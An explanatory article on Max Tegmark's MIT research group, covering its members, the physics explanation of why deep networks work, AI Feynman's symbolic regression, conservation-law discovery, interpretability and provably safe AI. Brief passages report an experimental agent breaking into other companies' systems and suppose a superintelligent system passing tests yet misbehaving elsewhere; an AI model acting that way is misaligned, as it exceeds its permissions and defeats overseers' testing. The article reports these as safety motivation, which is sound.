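# Max Tegmark's MIT research group, from physics-inspired machine learning to interpretability and provably safe AI

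## The MIT group, its members and the order of its work

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), leads the Tegmark AI Safety Group. The group mainly studies mechanistic interpretability, which means taking a neural network that already does something intelligent and working out from its internal numbers what algorithm it runs and what its parts encode. The work began in the second half of the 2010s with the sort of question a physicist would ask about machine learning. By 2026 Tegmark was describing the much larger ambition of having AI systems turn what they have learned into software that comes with a mathematical proof that it does its job.

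Tegmark came to the field from cosmology. According to MIT's *Max Tegmark*, a staff biography, he left his native Sweden in 1990, received his doctorate from Berkeley in 1994 and arrived at MIT in 2004 after posts in Munich, Princeton and Philadelphia. He spent about twenty-five years mainly on cosmology and quantum information. Much of the cosmology consisted of using new measurements to narrow down the values of free parameters in models of the universe. A neural network is also a formula with free parameters, but a large one has billions of them, and nobody chose a physical meaning for any of them in advance. Tegmark still works with HERA, a radio telescope project, but the MIT biography gives his main subject as "the physics of intelligence", which uses physics-based methods to understand both brains and AI. He is best known to the general public for *Life 3.0* (2017), a book about the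 futures that advanced AI might bring.

### People and institutions

Tegmark does his AI research within two MIT centres, the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI) and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile page, *Max Tegmark*. The home page of the Tegmark AI Safety Group lists four doctoral students, Ziming Liu, Eric J. Michaud, David D. Baek and Josh Engels, and one master's student, Subhash Kantamneni. The list probably dates from 2025 at the latest, because Kantamneni had a place on a doctoral programme at Berkeley by April of that year, according to SCAI's contributor biography, *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025).

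The students' papers roughly track the group's change in subject. ML Anthology's *Tegmark, Max*, an index of machine-learning papers, has 37 entries for Tegmark from 2017 to 2025. Liu co-wrote 14 of them, starting in 2021, on physics-inspired models, delayed generalization and new network designs. Engels co-wrote nine, all from 2025 and most about the internals of language models. Michaud co-wrote eight, across both areas. The index counts a few papers twice, once for a workshop and once for a conference or journal, so these numbers are rough.

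Undergraduates and master's students also do much of the work. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised, Lad (2024) removed and swapped whole layers of large language models. The models stayed accurate, which led him to propose that they process text in stages. Tegmark also supervised Kantamneni's *Towards AI Safety via Interpretability and Oversight*, in which oversight means methods for keeping a check on AI systems.

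Tegmark also co-founded two organisations that are separate from the MIT group. He chairs the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, which does advocacy and gives grants. In the podcast interview *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, Wiblin and Harris (2022) trace the institute's early conference and open letter on AI to his New Year's resolution for 2015 to stop complaining about things he was not trying to fix. Most of his public statements on regulation belong to this advocacy work. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent had broken into other companies' systems, he argued for oversight of the industry on the American news programme Democracy Now!, whose headline, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, came from his description of AI. The Beneficial AI Foundation is closer to the group's technical work and focuses on verified software,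 meaning programs with machine-checked proofs.

### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. It takes a list of numbers as input (the brightness of pixels, say, or codes for words), passes the list through a series of layers, and gives another list as output. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a number of its own, a weight, adds up the products together with one further adjustable number, the bias, and puts the total through a simple fixed function. One common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive totals as they are and turns negative ones into zero. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, the neuron's output is then

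a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

A network's weights and biases are its parameters. In the conversation with Wiblin and Harris, Tegmark called them knobs and spoke of black boxes with 200 billion of them.

Training means turning the knobs until the outputs are good, and for that someone has to define "good". The loss is a number that measures how far the network's answers lie from the correct ones. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained small networks to do simple tasks on lists of whole numbers, and used the loss

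ℓ = ½ log[1 + (x − y)²],

where x is the network's answer and y the right one. An answer that is off by 1 costs about 0.35, and an answer that is off by 10 costs about 2.3. The more usual squared error would charge 1 and 100, and the team found that the gentler penalty made training more stable. A training program works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, takes a new batch of examples and starts again. In these experiments it did so for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, with 4,096 examples in each batch.

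A network with enough weights can reach a low loss on its training data, the examples used to adjust the weights, by storing the answers without finding any rule. Researchers therefore also check it on test data, a separate set of examples not used in training. A network has generalized if it does well on both sets, and memorized if it does well only on the training data. Michaud and colleagues accepted a network only if it got every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples.

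The remaining term is representation. When a network processes an input, each neuron outputs a number called its activation, and the list of activations at a given layer is the network's representation of that input. This list can be treated as a point in space, with one coordinate per neuron, so one can plot the points for thousands of inputs and look for a pattern. Michaud and colleagues did this for a network that had learned to add two binary numbers digit by digit. Each step of the addition requires keeping track of two bits, the digit to write down and a carry bit that records whether there is a 1 to carry. The plot showed 10,000 points in four tight clusters, one for each combination of the two bits, although nobody had programmed the network to use a carry bit.

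Looking at the weights directly is less useful, because many different sets of weights do exactly the same thing. For example, if you multiply a hidden ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network's output does not change. Random starting values determine which of these equivalent sets a training run ends up with. The remedy is to transform the weights into a standard form before reading them. Michaud and colleagues compared this with the way physicists fix a gauge, which means picking one of many equivalent descriptions of the same physical situation, and the comparison is a good example of what a physics background contributes here.

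### Intelligible intelligence

Tegmark calls the goal of this work intelligible intelligence. He used the term in a 2018 plenary talk at IJCAI, a large AI conference, and has given at least one other talk under that title. Gulf Times' *MIT professor to speak on AI at HBKU tomorrow*, which announced the other talk, describes its subject as AI that is simpler than today's black-box networks but equally powerful. The reasoning is that people can trust a simpler model more because they can understand it.

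Tegmark described the idea to Wiblin and Harris as first training a black box to do something clever, then extracting its knowledge and putting that into a safer system. His favourite example at the time was a program that received tables of numbers from 100 famous or complicated physics equations and had to find the formula behind each. Johannes Kepler took four years to work out from planetary data that planets move in ellipses, and the code took an hour with the same data. The comparison somewhat favours the code, because people had already chosen which variables went into the table. But the example matters because the result is a formula, which anyone can read and test without looking at the network.

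In the 2022 interview, Tegmark also said he had hoped that strong AI would be harder to build, leaving more time for safety work, and that people would understand more about how the systems worked by the time they built it. Instead, companies had found that a fairly simple design got much better when they added data and computing power, which he called "the worst-case scenario". Intelligible intelligence is partly a response to this. In this approach, a black box can do the learning, but it should not be what people finally rely on.

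Engineers rely on testing for most purposes, but Tegmark wants proof for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at essentially every task. In a statement about his research interests on the Future of Life Institute's page *Max Tegmark*, he writes that he would trust such a system to be beneficial only "if I can prove it", because "no matter how smart it is, it can't do the impossible". A test covers only the situations that the testers thought of, and a system much cleverer than its testers may behave well in those but not in others. A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, however intelligent the system is. The assumptions could still be wrong, and so could the choice of what to prove, since "beneficial" doesn't yet have a mathematical definition and someone has to supply one.

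### The work in order

The main lines, with dates of publication or first release, run as follows.

- 2016: Tegmark and Henry Lin offer a physicist's explanation of why fairly small networks do well on real data.
- 2018: David Rolnick and Tegmark study what a network gains from having more layers.
- 2020: Silviu-Marian Udrescu and others build AI Feynman, the program that searches for formulas in tables of data.
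- 2022: Liu, Michaud and others explain grokking, a network's delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing.
- 2023: Ziqian Zhong, Liu and others find two different algorithms in small networks that do the same arithmetic, and Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose provably safe AI.
- 2024: Wes Gurnee and Tegmark look for places and dates inside language models, Michaud, Liao and others turn small networks into Python programs, and Liu and others introduce Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which put the learned functions on the connections.
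- 2025: Kantamneni, Engels and others test whether sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for reading language models, are of practical use.
- 2025–2026: Tegmark and collaborators turn to AI that writes software together with proofs.

The group's research went in several directions. In 2022 and 2023 Liu and Tegmark also worked with Yilun Xu and others on image-generating programs that use a method from the physics of electric charges. In 2025 the group published on "narrow AI", systems with only some of the skills of a general one, and on how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Separately, Tegmark is interested in using machine learning to detect bias in news reports.

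Two of the 2023 projects on the home page of the Tegmark AI Safety Group took very different approaches to understanding neural networks. One of them, brain-inspired modular training, changes how a network forms so that there is less to decipher afterwards. Liu, Eric Gan and Tegmark gave each neuron a position in space and trained the network to keep its connections short, as brains do. The resulting networks had few connections and separate parts for separate tasks, which makes them much easier to analyze.

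Michaud, Liu, Uzay Girit and Tegmark sought to explain the scaling law seen in ordinary networks, whose error falls as a power of their size. Their explanation assumes that a network learns separate skills, starting with those needed most often. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), a network that has learned the first n skills still fails on all the others, and adding up their frequencies gives an error proportional to 1/n^α, which is a power law. The smooth curve would then be made up of many small, sudden gains, and interpretability researchers could hope to find each skill separately.

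### The present aim

The Tegmark AI Safety Group says it aims, in increasing order of ambition, to diagnose whether an AI system is trustworthy, to improve its trustworthiness, and to guarantee it. The last two aims require ways to automatically extract what a network learned in training. To guarantee trustworthiness, the extracted knowledge must then be rebuilt in a form that allows formal proofs about its behavior. The group is also interested in using game theory to work out how to give people and companies an incentive to use AI for the common good.

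In recent years Tegmark has most emphasized guaranteed safety. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) argued that guardrails that only try to prevent harm are not enough against a superintelligent adversary, and that the harm should be impossible according to the laws of physics. Another talk with the same title proposes that developers stop planning to deploy their most powerful networks and instead use them to learn new algorithms and knowledge. They would then "vericode" the results, which means having AI write them as formally verified software.

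*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), with Tegmark as last author, introduced a test for the second half of that plan. It gives a language model 12,504 precise statements of what a program must do, and the model has to write each program and prove that it meets the statement. Interpretability addresses the separate problem of extracting the knowledge from a network.

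Tegmark (2026) calls this problem the ultimate challenge for the field in *Neural network interpretability*, the abstract of a talk dated 1 September 2026. He wants networks to do the exporting themselves, "much like a human can export the algorithms and knowledge" that a brain has learned. For example, someone who has mastered long division can write a program for it. People can do this for only a modest part of what they know, as the speaker in the undated *Provably Safe AI* talk grants, and cats cannot do it at all. The speaker conjectures that the share grows with intelligence, so that systems close to superintelligence could write down much more of what they know than people can. The conjecture matters because, if a large part of a network's ability cannot be exported, the verified software will be weaker than the original network, and the network's owner will have a reason to run the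 network anyway.

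## Why neural networks suit data from physics

Tegmark's first paper on how neural networks work, *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016), asks why networks of a practical size succeed at tasks such as recognizing a cat in a photograph, when a simple count suggests they should fail. "Deep" means having many layers, and "cheap" means having few parameters. The paper's answer, reached without looking inside any particular network, is that the laws of physics make most real data unusually simple. Tegmark repeats this argument for general readers in *Life 3.0*.

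### The counting puzzle

A rule for deciding whether a black-and-white image of n pixels shows a cat must answer yes or no for each of the 2ⁿ possible images, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules. With three pixels, there are 8 images and 256 rules. Specifying one rule generally requires writing down its answer for every image, which takes 2ⁿ bits. Once n passes 260, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe, and even an image 17 pixels square has 289 pixels.

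Mathematicians proved around 1989 that a network with a single hidden layer between input and output can approximate any reasonable function as closely as you like. But the theorems set no limit on the number of neurons, and most functions require impossibly many. Networks small enough to build can therefore represent only a tiny fraction of the possible functions. Lin and colleagues set out to explain why the functions people care about tend to belong to that fraction.

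### From Bayes' rule to an energy

A classifier receives an input x, say an image, and has to give the probability of each label y, such as "cat" or "dog". Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of the opposite question, how probable the image is if we already know the label:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) p(y′),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Now define H_y(x) = −ln p(x|y), which is large when the image would be surprising for that label. Physicists call the same quantity a Hamiltonian, or energy, because a system in thermal equilibrium is found in a given state with a probability proportional to e^(−H). If we also write μ_y = −ln p(y), Bayes' rule becomes

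p(y|x) = e^(−H_y(x) − μ_y) / Σ e^(−H_y′(x) − μ_y′).

Most classifiers already end with this operation, called a softmax. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and an image has energy 2 as a cat and 4 as a dog. The exponentials e⁻² and e⁻⁴ are 0.135 and 0.018, so the probability that the image shows a cat is 0.135/0.153, or 88%. The rest of the network only has to compute the energies, so the size it needs depends on how complicated they are.

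A polynomial can approximate a smooth energy function. It is a sum of terms such as x₁, x₁x₂ and x₁²x₃, each with its own coefficient. A general polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n+d)!/(n!d!) coefficients, a number that quickly becomes unmanageable as n and d grow. Lin and colleagues identify three features of physics that reduce this number, and illustrate the reduction with a microphone that records air pressure at n successive moments. The figures below are for n = 1,000.

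- **Low degree.** If the energy has degree 2, it has 501,501 coefficients. The Hamiltonian of the standard model of particle physics has degree 4, and the usual approximations for electromagnetism, fluids and magnets have degrees from 2 to 4. Sums of many small independent effects also tend to follow a bell curve, whose energy has degree 2.
- **Locality.** Things directly affect only what is next to them. If each pressure reading interacts only with its neighbours, about 2,000 coefficients remain.
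- **Symmetry.** If the same law holds at every moment, all the readings share the same coefficients, and 3 remain.

These simplifications can disappear before the data reach a network. Discarding some of the variables in a very simple Hamiltonian usually leaves a complicated distribution over the rest. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that simple Hamiltonians are much more common than they would be if polynomials were chosen at random.

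### Multiplying with four neurons

To compute a polynomial, a network has to add and multiply. Neurons already add their inputs, and Lin and colleagues showed that four of them can also multiply two numbers u and v. The method uses the curvature of σ, the fixed function that each neuron applies to its total. Near zero, a smooth σ(s) is roughly σ(0) + σ′(0)s + ½σ″(0)s². In the sum σ(s) + σ(−s) the middle terms cancel, which leaves a constant plus a multiple of s². Since (u+v)² − (u−v)² = 4uv, the product is

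uv ≈ [σ(u+v) + σ(−u−v) − σ(u−v) − σ(v−u)] / 4σ″(0).

Four neurons can approximately multiply 3 by 2 using σ(s) = ln(1 + eˢ), a smooth relative of the ReLU for which 4σ″(0) = 1. The approximation is good only near zero, so both numbers are first divided by ten. The neurons then receive 0.5, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.1, and their outputs are 0.9741, 0.4741, 0.7444 and 0.6444. The sum of the first two outputs minus the sum of the last two is 0.0594, and multiplying by 100 to undo the scaling gives 5.94. Dividing 3 and 2 by a hundred instead gives 5.999 after rescaling.

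Changing the weights improved the accuracy without adding neurons. However, the final weight grows from 100 to 10,000, and perfect accuracy would require infinite weights. The method also fails for the ReLU, because it consists of two straight pieces and has no curvature. A ReLU network needs more and more neurons as the permitted error shrinks.

### Why depth helps

This explains why networks can be small. To explain why many layers help, Lin and colleagues look at how data are generated. Their main example comes from cosmology, Tegmark's old field. A few cosmological parameters, such as the density of dark matter, determine the statistics of the density ripples in the early universe, which take about 10⁴ numbers to describe. The ripples determine a map of the microwave background radiation (10⁸ numbers). Our galaxy adds radio noise to produce the maps of the sky (10⁹), and a satellite turns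 these into raw measurements (10¹²). Each stage depends only on the one before it, so the stages form a Markov chain.

A cosmologist has to go the other way, from the measurements back to the parameters. Lin and colleagues proved that this can be done one stage at a time without losing any information about the parameters. At each stage, a function compresses the data into the shortest summary that retains all the surviving information about the stage above. The complete calculation is a chain of these simpler functions, and a deep network can reproduce each one with a few layers. Working in stages also takes much less computing. In the cosmology example, the number of operations in the last function grows as the cube of the number of inputs, so it takes roughly 10¹² operations on 10⁴ numbers, compared with 10³⁶ on the raw data.

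A shallower network might do the same job as a deep one with as few neurons. To settle this, Lin and colleagues define the flattening cost as the number of neurons in the smallest shallower network that matches a deep one to a given accuracy, divided by the number in the deep one. They call any proof that this cost exceeds 1 a no-flattening theorem. Their main theorem concerns multiplying n numbers, which a deep network can do in pairs. With eight numbers, the first layer forms four products using 16 neurons, the second forms two using 8, and the third forms the final product using 4, for a total of 28. A network with a single hidden layer needs 2ⁿ neurons, which is 256 for eight numbers. With 32 numbers, the deep network needs 124 neurons and the shallow one needs 4,294,967,296.

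The shallow network does badly because each of its neurons receives only one weighted sum of all the inputs. With three inputs, the useful part of a neuron's output is the cube of that sum. The cube of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ contains the desired product x₁x₂x₃, but it also contains x₁³, x₁²x₂ and other terms. To cancel these, the network uses one neuron for each pattern of plus and minus signs on the inputs, or eight neurons for three inputs.

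Flattening a network into fewer layers can require many more connections, even for linear networks, whose neurons only add and multiply by weights. For example, a linear network that passes 1,000 inputs through a middle layer of 10 neurons to 1,000 outputs has 20,000 connections. Without the middle layer, the same calculation generally needs a million.

### How deep is deep enough

Lin and colleagues proved their multiplication theorem for networks that match the product term by term near zero. That left open whether a small shallow network could approximate the product over a whole range of inputs in some other way. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (Rolnick and Tegmark, 2017) showed that a single hidden layer still needs exactly 2ⁿ neurons to multiply n inputs with arbitrarily small error everywhere in the range. The proof differentiates the equation that the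 network has to satisfy, once for every subset of the inputs. This gives 2ⁿ independent conditions, and a network with fewer neurons cannot meet all of them. The bound holds only when the permitted error is small enough, so a shallow network that gives rough answers could be smaller.

The same reasoning applies to powers. A network with a single hidden layer needs 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) neurons to multiply the cubes of ten variables together, while a deep network needs at most 180. Rolnick and Tegmark extended the result to all polynomials with few terms, which include many natural functions.

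Rolnick and Tegmark also studied networks of moderate depth. To multiply 16 numbers with two hidden layers, the first layer can multiply four groups of four, using 2⁴ = 16 neurons per group, and the second can multiply the four results with another 16, for a total of 80 neurons. One hidden layer would need 65,536. In general, multiplying n numbers with k hidden layers takes at most about n^((k−1)/k) · 2^(n^(1/k)) neurons. Rolnick and Tegmark conjectured, but did not prove, that the exponent must grow at least as fast as n^(1/k). If so, a network with no more than about a thousand neurons per layer needs roughly log₁₀ n layers, or six for a million inputs.

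To test the conjecture, Rolnick and Tegmark trained networks of various widths and depths to multiply 20 numbers between 0 and 2. The width needed for a low error fell quickly with depth, much as the formula predicts. ReLU networks behaved similarly, although the theorems do not cover them. But the theorems only concern whether suitable weights exist, and they note that some functions that are easy to compute take exponentially long to learn.

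### The dispute over renormalization

Renormalization is a standard method in physics for deriving large-scale behavior from small-scale detail. A common test case is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. You might replace each small block of magnets with one that points the way most of them do, work out the energy function for the new grid, and repeat. This resembles the way a deep network turns pixels into edges and edges into objects. In *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, Mehta and Schwab (2014) claimed that the likeness was exact for networks built from restricted Boltzmann machines, which have one visible and one hidden layer and learn to reproduce the probability distribution of unlabelled data.

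In the first version of their paper, Lin and Tegmark objected that renormalization usually preserves the partition function Z, the sum of e^(−H) over all states, and showed that preserving Z is not enough to preserve the distribution of the data. For example, if a magnet has two states, each with weight 1, then Z = 2 and each state has probability ½. If adding hidden variables changes the weights to 1.5 and 0.5, Z is still 2, but the probabilities are now ¾ and ¼.

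Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* that they agreed with this and had never claimed otherwise. Their mapping used a stricter requirement, the trace condition, under which the hidden variables must multiply the weight of every visible state by exactly 1. The example above breaks this condition because it multiplies one weight by 1.5 and the other by 0.5. Lin and Tegmark's counterexample breaks it too. Schwab and Mehta admitted that a typographical error in their 2014 paper might have caused the confusion by implying that the two requirements were equivalent.

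They were right about the counterexample. In the later version of their paper, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick accepted the clarification but argued that even the trace condition is not enough to define renormalization. Two systems that do not interact satisfy it trivially, so one would count as a renormalized version of the other even if they were unrelated. A physicist who renormalizes a magnet also decides beforehand which features matter, such as its overall magnetization, while a network learning from unlabelled data is not told which features matter. This second point seems stronger to me because it identifies something the mapping leaves out.

 

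Later work on the Ising model has not settled whether neural networks perform renormalization. According to *Optimal Real-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations with Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), the physicists Koch-Janusz and Ringel held that the usual training of restricted Boltzmann machines does not. The paper's own experiments suggest otherwise, since a similar kind of training produced a good renormalization step that removed long-range interactions. *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group and Deep Learning in the Ising Model* (2023) reports an exact match for a one-dimensional row of magnets but only a resemblance for a two-dimensional grid. Physicists already knew the important features of the Ising model, so we can learn little about photographs from these results. Physicists also use renormalization without claiming that networks perform it.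 For example, *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) uses it to study how a network's error falls with size.

### Beyond physical data

Lin and colleagues expected drawings, text and music to have more complicated energies than simple physical systems, but to resemble the natural data that inspired them much more than they resemble random functions. For language, this explains why learning is possible at all, since text is far from random, but it does not provide the three simplifications. Locality fails because a pronoun can refer to a name several pages earlier, and a low-degree polynomial is not an obvious way to describe words. Lin and colleagues also argue that classical physics generates practically all data through a Markov chain. They concede that this may be an inefficient description, and for a novel it would be.

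The argument about depth applies better to text. A writer has a purpose, then chooses a point, a sentence and finally words, and a network might usefully reverse those steps. But that is an analogy, and no one in this debate has measured the steps for text as cosmologists have for the microwave background.

Another objection is that the argument answers only part of the question. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) calls the paper by Lin and colleagues influential and takes up its point that networks' success depends on facts about the world as well as on mathematics. But it places "the real interest" in how networks find the functions that work, such as one that recognizes a dog from pixels. For example, a proof that 28 neurons can multiply eight numbers does not show that training will find the right weights.

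In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), including Tegmark's former student Eric Michaud, describe a similar shift among theorists, from asking what networks can represent to asking what happens during training. They propose a theory called learning mechanics, which would treat training as motion through the space of possible weights, much as mechanics treats the motion of objects. Their evidence includes simplified cases that mathematicians can solve completely, such as the deep linear networks that Lin and colleagues used, and simple laws that predict a network's error from its size. They prefer accurate predictions of typical behavior to guarantees about the worst case, whereas a no-flattening theorem concerns the best network that could exist.

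Simon and colleagues are arguing for their own field, and they admit that theory still plays little part in everyday practice. They also report that real data distributions "have defied simple characterization". Lin and colleagues had characterized such data by low degree, locality and symmetry, which works well where physicists already know the equations. Researchers still lack a comparable description of photographs and text.

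## Recovering formulas and conservation laws from data

Symbolic regression is the search for a short formula that fits a table of numbers. Each row holds the values of some input variables and the resulting value y. Ordinary regression only adjusts the numbers in a function whose form is chosen in advance, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression must also find the form. Kepler did this by hand for the orbit of Mars, after about 40 failed attempts.

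A computer could search for a formula by trying every string of symbols in order of length. With an alphabet of 15 symbols, there are about 760,000 strings of length 5, 580 billion of length 10 and 4.4 × 10¹⁷ of length 15. At a million strings a second, trying those of length 10 would take about a week and those of length 15 about 14,000 years. A program can skip the many strings that are not valid formulas, but the number of valid ones also grows exponentially with length.

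Many programs, including the commercial program Eureqa, therefore use genetic algorithms, which keep a population of formulas, combine and alter the better ones, and discard the rest. A genetic algorithm can get stuck on a formula that is fairly accurate but has the wrong form, because the parts of the right formula may be useless on their own. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, relied instead on the kind of simplicity that Lin and colleagues had described. Formulas in physics tend to have consistent units, low degree, symmetries and parts that can be separated. Each of these properties lets a program replace a hard search with an easier one.

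### How AI Feynman finds a formula

One of the equations that Udrescu and Tegmark took from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, a three-volume textbook, is Newton's law of gravitation for two masses at given positions:

F = Gm₁m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²].

The program receives only a table with nine inputs (G, the two masses and six coordinates), the force F, and the units of each.

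It starts with dimensional analysis, which uses the fact that both sides of an equation must have the same units. Gm₁²/x₁² is a force, so dividing F by it gives a pure number. The nine inputs also shrink to six ratios: a = m₂/m₁, b = x₂/x₁, and c, d, e and f, which are y₂, y₁, z₂ and z₁ divided by x₁. The law that remains to be found is

a / [(b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²].

The program then tries to fit polynomials up to degree 4, which only requires solving linear equations, and runs a brute-force search through strings of symbols. Brute force works well on short formulas. For example, the formula for relativistic momentum, mv/√(1 − v²/c²), takes 14 symbols in the program's notation. Dividing by mv leaves 1/√(1 − a²), where a is v/c, and this takes only 7. The program solved this problem in 13 seconds. The gravitation formula is still too complicated at this stage.

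The program then trains a neural network on the table, only to estimate the function at points that are not in the table, which the later tests require. To test for a symmetry, the program raises c and d by the same amount and compares the network's outputs before and after. If they agree to within seven times the network's usual error, the function depends only on the difference c − d, and one new variable g can replace both. In the same way, h replaces e and f, which leaves four variables.

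The program also tests whether the function is a product of two parts with no variables in common. If f(x, y) is such a product, then f(5, 4) must equal f(5, 3) · f(2, 4) / f(2, 3), where x = 2 and y = 3 are fixed values chosen for the test. For f = x²y, f(5, 4) is 100, and the calculation also gives 75 · 16 / 12 = 100. For f = x + y, it gives 8 · 6 / 5 = 9.6, but f(5, 4) is 9, so that function is not a product. In the gravitation problem, the test separates the variable a from the rest.

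The program then treats each part as a new problem and starts again from the first step. The first part is a. For the second, the program tries simple transformations of the output, such as the square root, the logarithm and the inverse. The inverse is b² − 2b + 1 + g² + h², a polynomial of degree 2, which the program finds by solving the linear equations. The process took about 100 minutes and needed a million data points. When Udrescu and Tegmark withheld the units, the program still found the law, but had to use the network six times.

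### The comparison with Eureqa

Udrescu and Tegmark built a database of 100 equations from the Feynman lectures, with one to nine variables each, leaving out equations with derivatives or integrals. For each equation they generated 100,000 rows of data by choosing the inputs at random, mostly between 1 and 5. A program had up to two hours of computing time per equation, and it succeeded if its formula minus the true one simplified to exactly zero. AI Feynman solved all 100, and Eureqa solved 71 (the paper's conclusions say 68).

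Udrescu and Tegmark note that they tuned their program on those 100 equations, so the better evidence comes from 20 harder equations from other physics textbooks, which they chose after fixing the settings. AI Feynman solved 18 of these and Eureqa solved three. On a third collection, mostly arbitrary combinations of functions, AI Feynman's lead was smaller, with a success rate of 66.7% against Eureqa's 48.9%. Udrescu and Tegmark attribute this to the lack of symmetry and separability in such formulas, which fits their account of why the program works.

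One of the two failures on the harder set was the formula for the power of gravitational waves. After dimensional analysis, it becomes a multiple of a²(1 + a)/b⁵, which separates into a part with a and a part with b. The program relies on a neural network to detect such separations, but the fifth power made the values vary so widely that the network fitted them poorly, and the program missed this one. Brute force would have needed about two years to find the formula without separating it.

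The choice of Eureqa for comparison has also drawn criticism. Udrescu and Tegmark called it by far the best competitor, but La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021) argue in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* that several methods published since 2009 would probably beat it in a controlled test. Eureqa's code is not public, so nobody can give it the same number of attempts as other methods or find out why it does better or worse.

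### Trading accuracy against length

The first version of AI Feynman accepted a formula if its error fell below a fixed threshold, which works badly on noisy data. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) dropped most such thresholds. The program instead returns every formula it finds for which no other is both shorter and more accurate, a set known as the Pareto frontier. Given data on how kinetic energy depends on mass, velocity and the speed of light, it returned four formulas, including the classical ½mv² and Einstein's longer, more accurate one. The user can then decide how much extra accuracy justifies a longer formula.

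A formula's length and its error are both measured in bits. The classical formula for kinetic energy is 13.6 bits long. It has six symbols of four kinds (m, v, × and /), which take 2 bits each, and the number 2 takes another 1.6. An error of size r adds ½ log₂[1 + (r/ε)²] bits, where ε is about 10⁻⁹. An error of 1 adds 30 bits and an error of 1,000 adds 40, whereas the squared error would be a million times as large for the second. As a result, a few wildly wrong measurements hardly affect the result.

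Tegmark and Tailin Wu had already used this measure in *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning* (2018), which concerned learning from data without labelled answers. AI Feynman 2.0 also took "snapping" from that project. Snapping replaces a fitted number such as 1.9998 with a nearby whole number or fraction and keeps the new formula if it lies on the frontier.

The second version also finds more kinds of structure. The first could only detect that two variables enter as a sum, difference, product or ratio. The second uses the direction in which the network's output rises fastest. If x and y matter only through some combination of the two, as in z(x² + y²), that direction in the x–y plane is the same for every z. In x² + yz, it changes with z. The program can therefore detect a combination before finding its formula, and it starts the slow search for the formula only after detecting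 one.

Udrescu and colleagues added random noise to the outputs and recorded the highest noise level at which the program still found the right formula. The new version solved 73 of the 100 Feynman equations with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the highest level they tried. The old version solved none at that level and 39 at 0.01. They also chose a dozen new equations before testing any of them. The new version solved all of them, while the old one solved five.

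### Counting conserved quantities

A conservation law states that a quantity, such as energy, stays the same as a system changes. In *AI Poincaré*, Liu and Tegmark (2020) look for these laws in trajectories, or records of a system's motion, without using the equations of motion.

The idea is to count conserved quantities geometrically. The state of a weight on a spring is a point in a plane, with position and momentum as its coordinates. If energy is conserved, the point stays on a closed curve. The plane has two dimensions and the curve has one, so there is one conserved quantity. In general, the number of conserved quantities is the number of dimensions available minus the number that the trajectory covers. The state of three bodies moving under gravity has 18 dimensions, because each body has three numbers for position and three for momentum. The mathematician Henri Poincaré proved that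 this system has only ten conserved quantities, which leaves eight dimensions for the trajectory.

Liu and Tegmark tested their program on five physical systems, looking for both the number of conserved quantities and their formulas. Working from trajectories does not guarantee that a program will find every law, so *AI Poincaré 2.0* (2022) starts from a system's differential equations. It represents candidate laws both as neural networks and as formulas, and checks that they are independent. The square of energy, for example, is conserved whenever energy is, so it is not a separate law.

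### Independent tests

La Cava and colleagues built SRBench, a benchmark for symbolic regression, and ran 14 programs on it, including the second version of AI Feynman. The benchmark includes 130 problems with known formulas, which come from the Feynman database and a collection of differential equations. Without noise, AI Feynman found the exact formula 53% of the time on average, compared with 27% for the next best program. Its lead came from the Feynman equations, since its results on the differential equations did not differ significantly from those of the other programs.

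AI Feynman lost this lead at noise levels above 0.01, where four other programs found the exact formula more often. La Cava and colleagues suggest that it may be brittle on noisy or real-world data, whereas Udrescu and colleagues had reported that it was much more robust. Scoring may explain part of the difference. SRBench accepts one final formula from each program, but AI Feynman 2.0 produces a whole frontier of formulas, which may include the right one even if a different one is submitted.

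SRBench also contains 122 problems with no known formula, from fields such as health, business and environmental science. On these, the programs have to predict new data accurately, and AI Feynman came last of 21 methods, behind plain linear regression. La Cava and colleagues suggest that few of these problems have the symmetries that the program looks for, which help it on physics problems.

In *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022), Matsubara and colleagues objected that the values in the Feynman data, drawn from small ranges, do not resemble real measurements. Even the gravitational constant is an input that takes random values of about the same size as the masses. They proposed ranges closer to what an experimenter would encounter.

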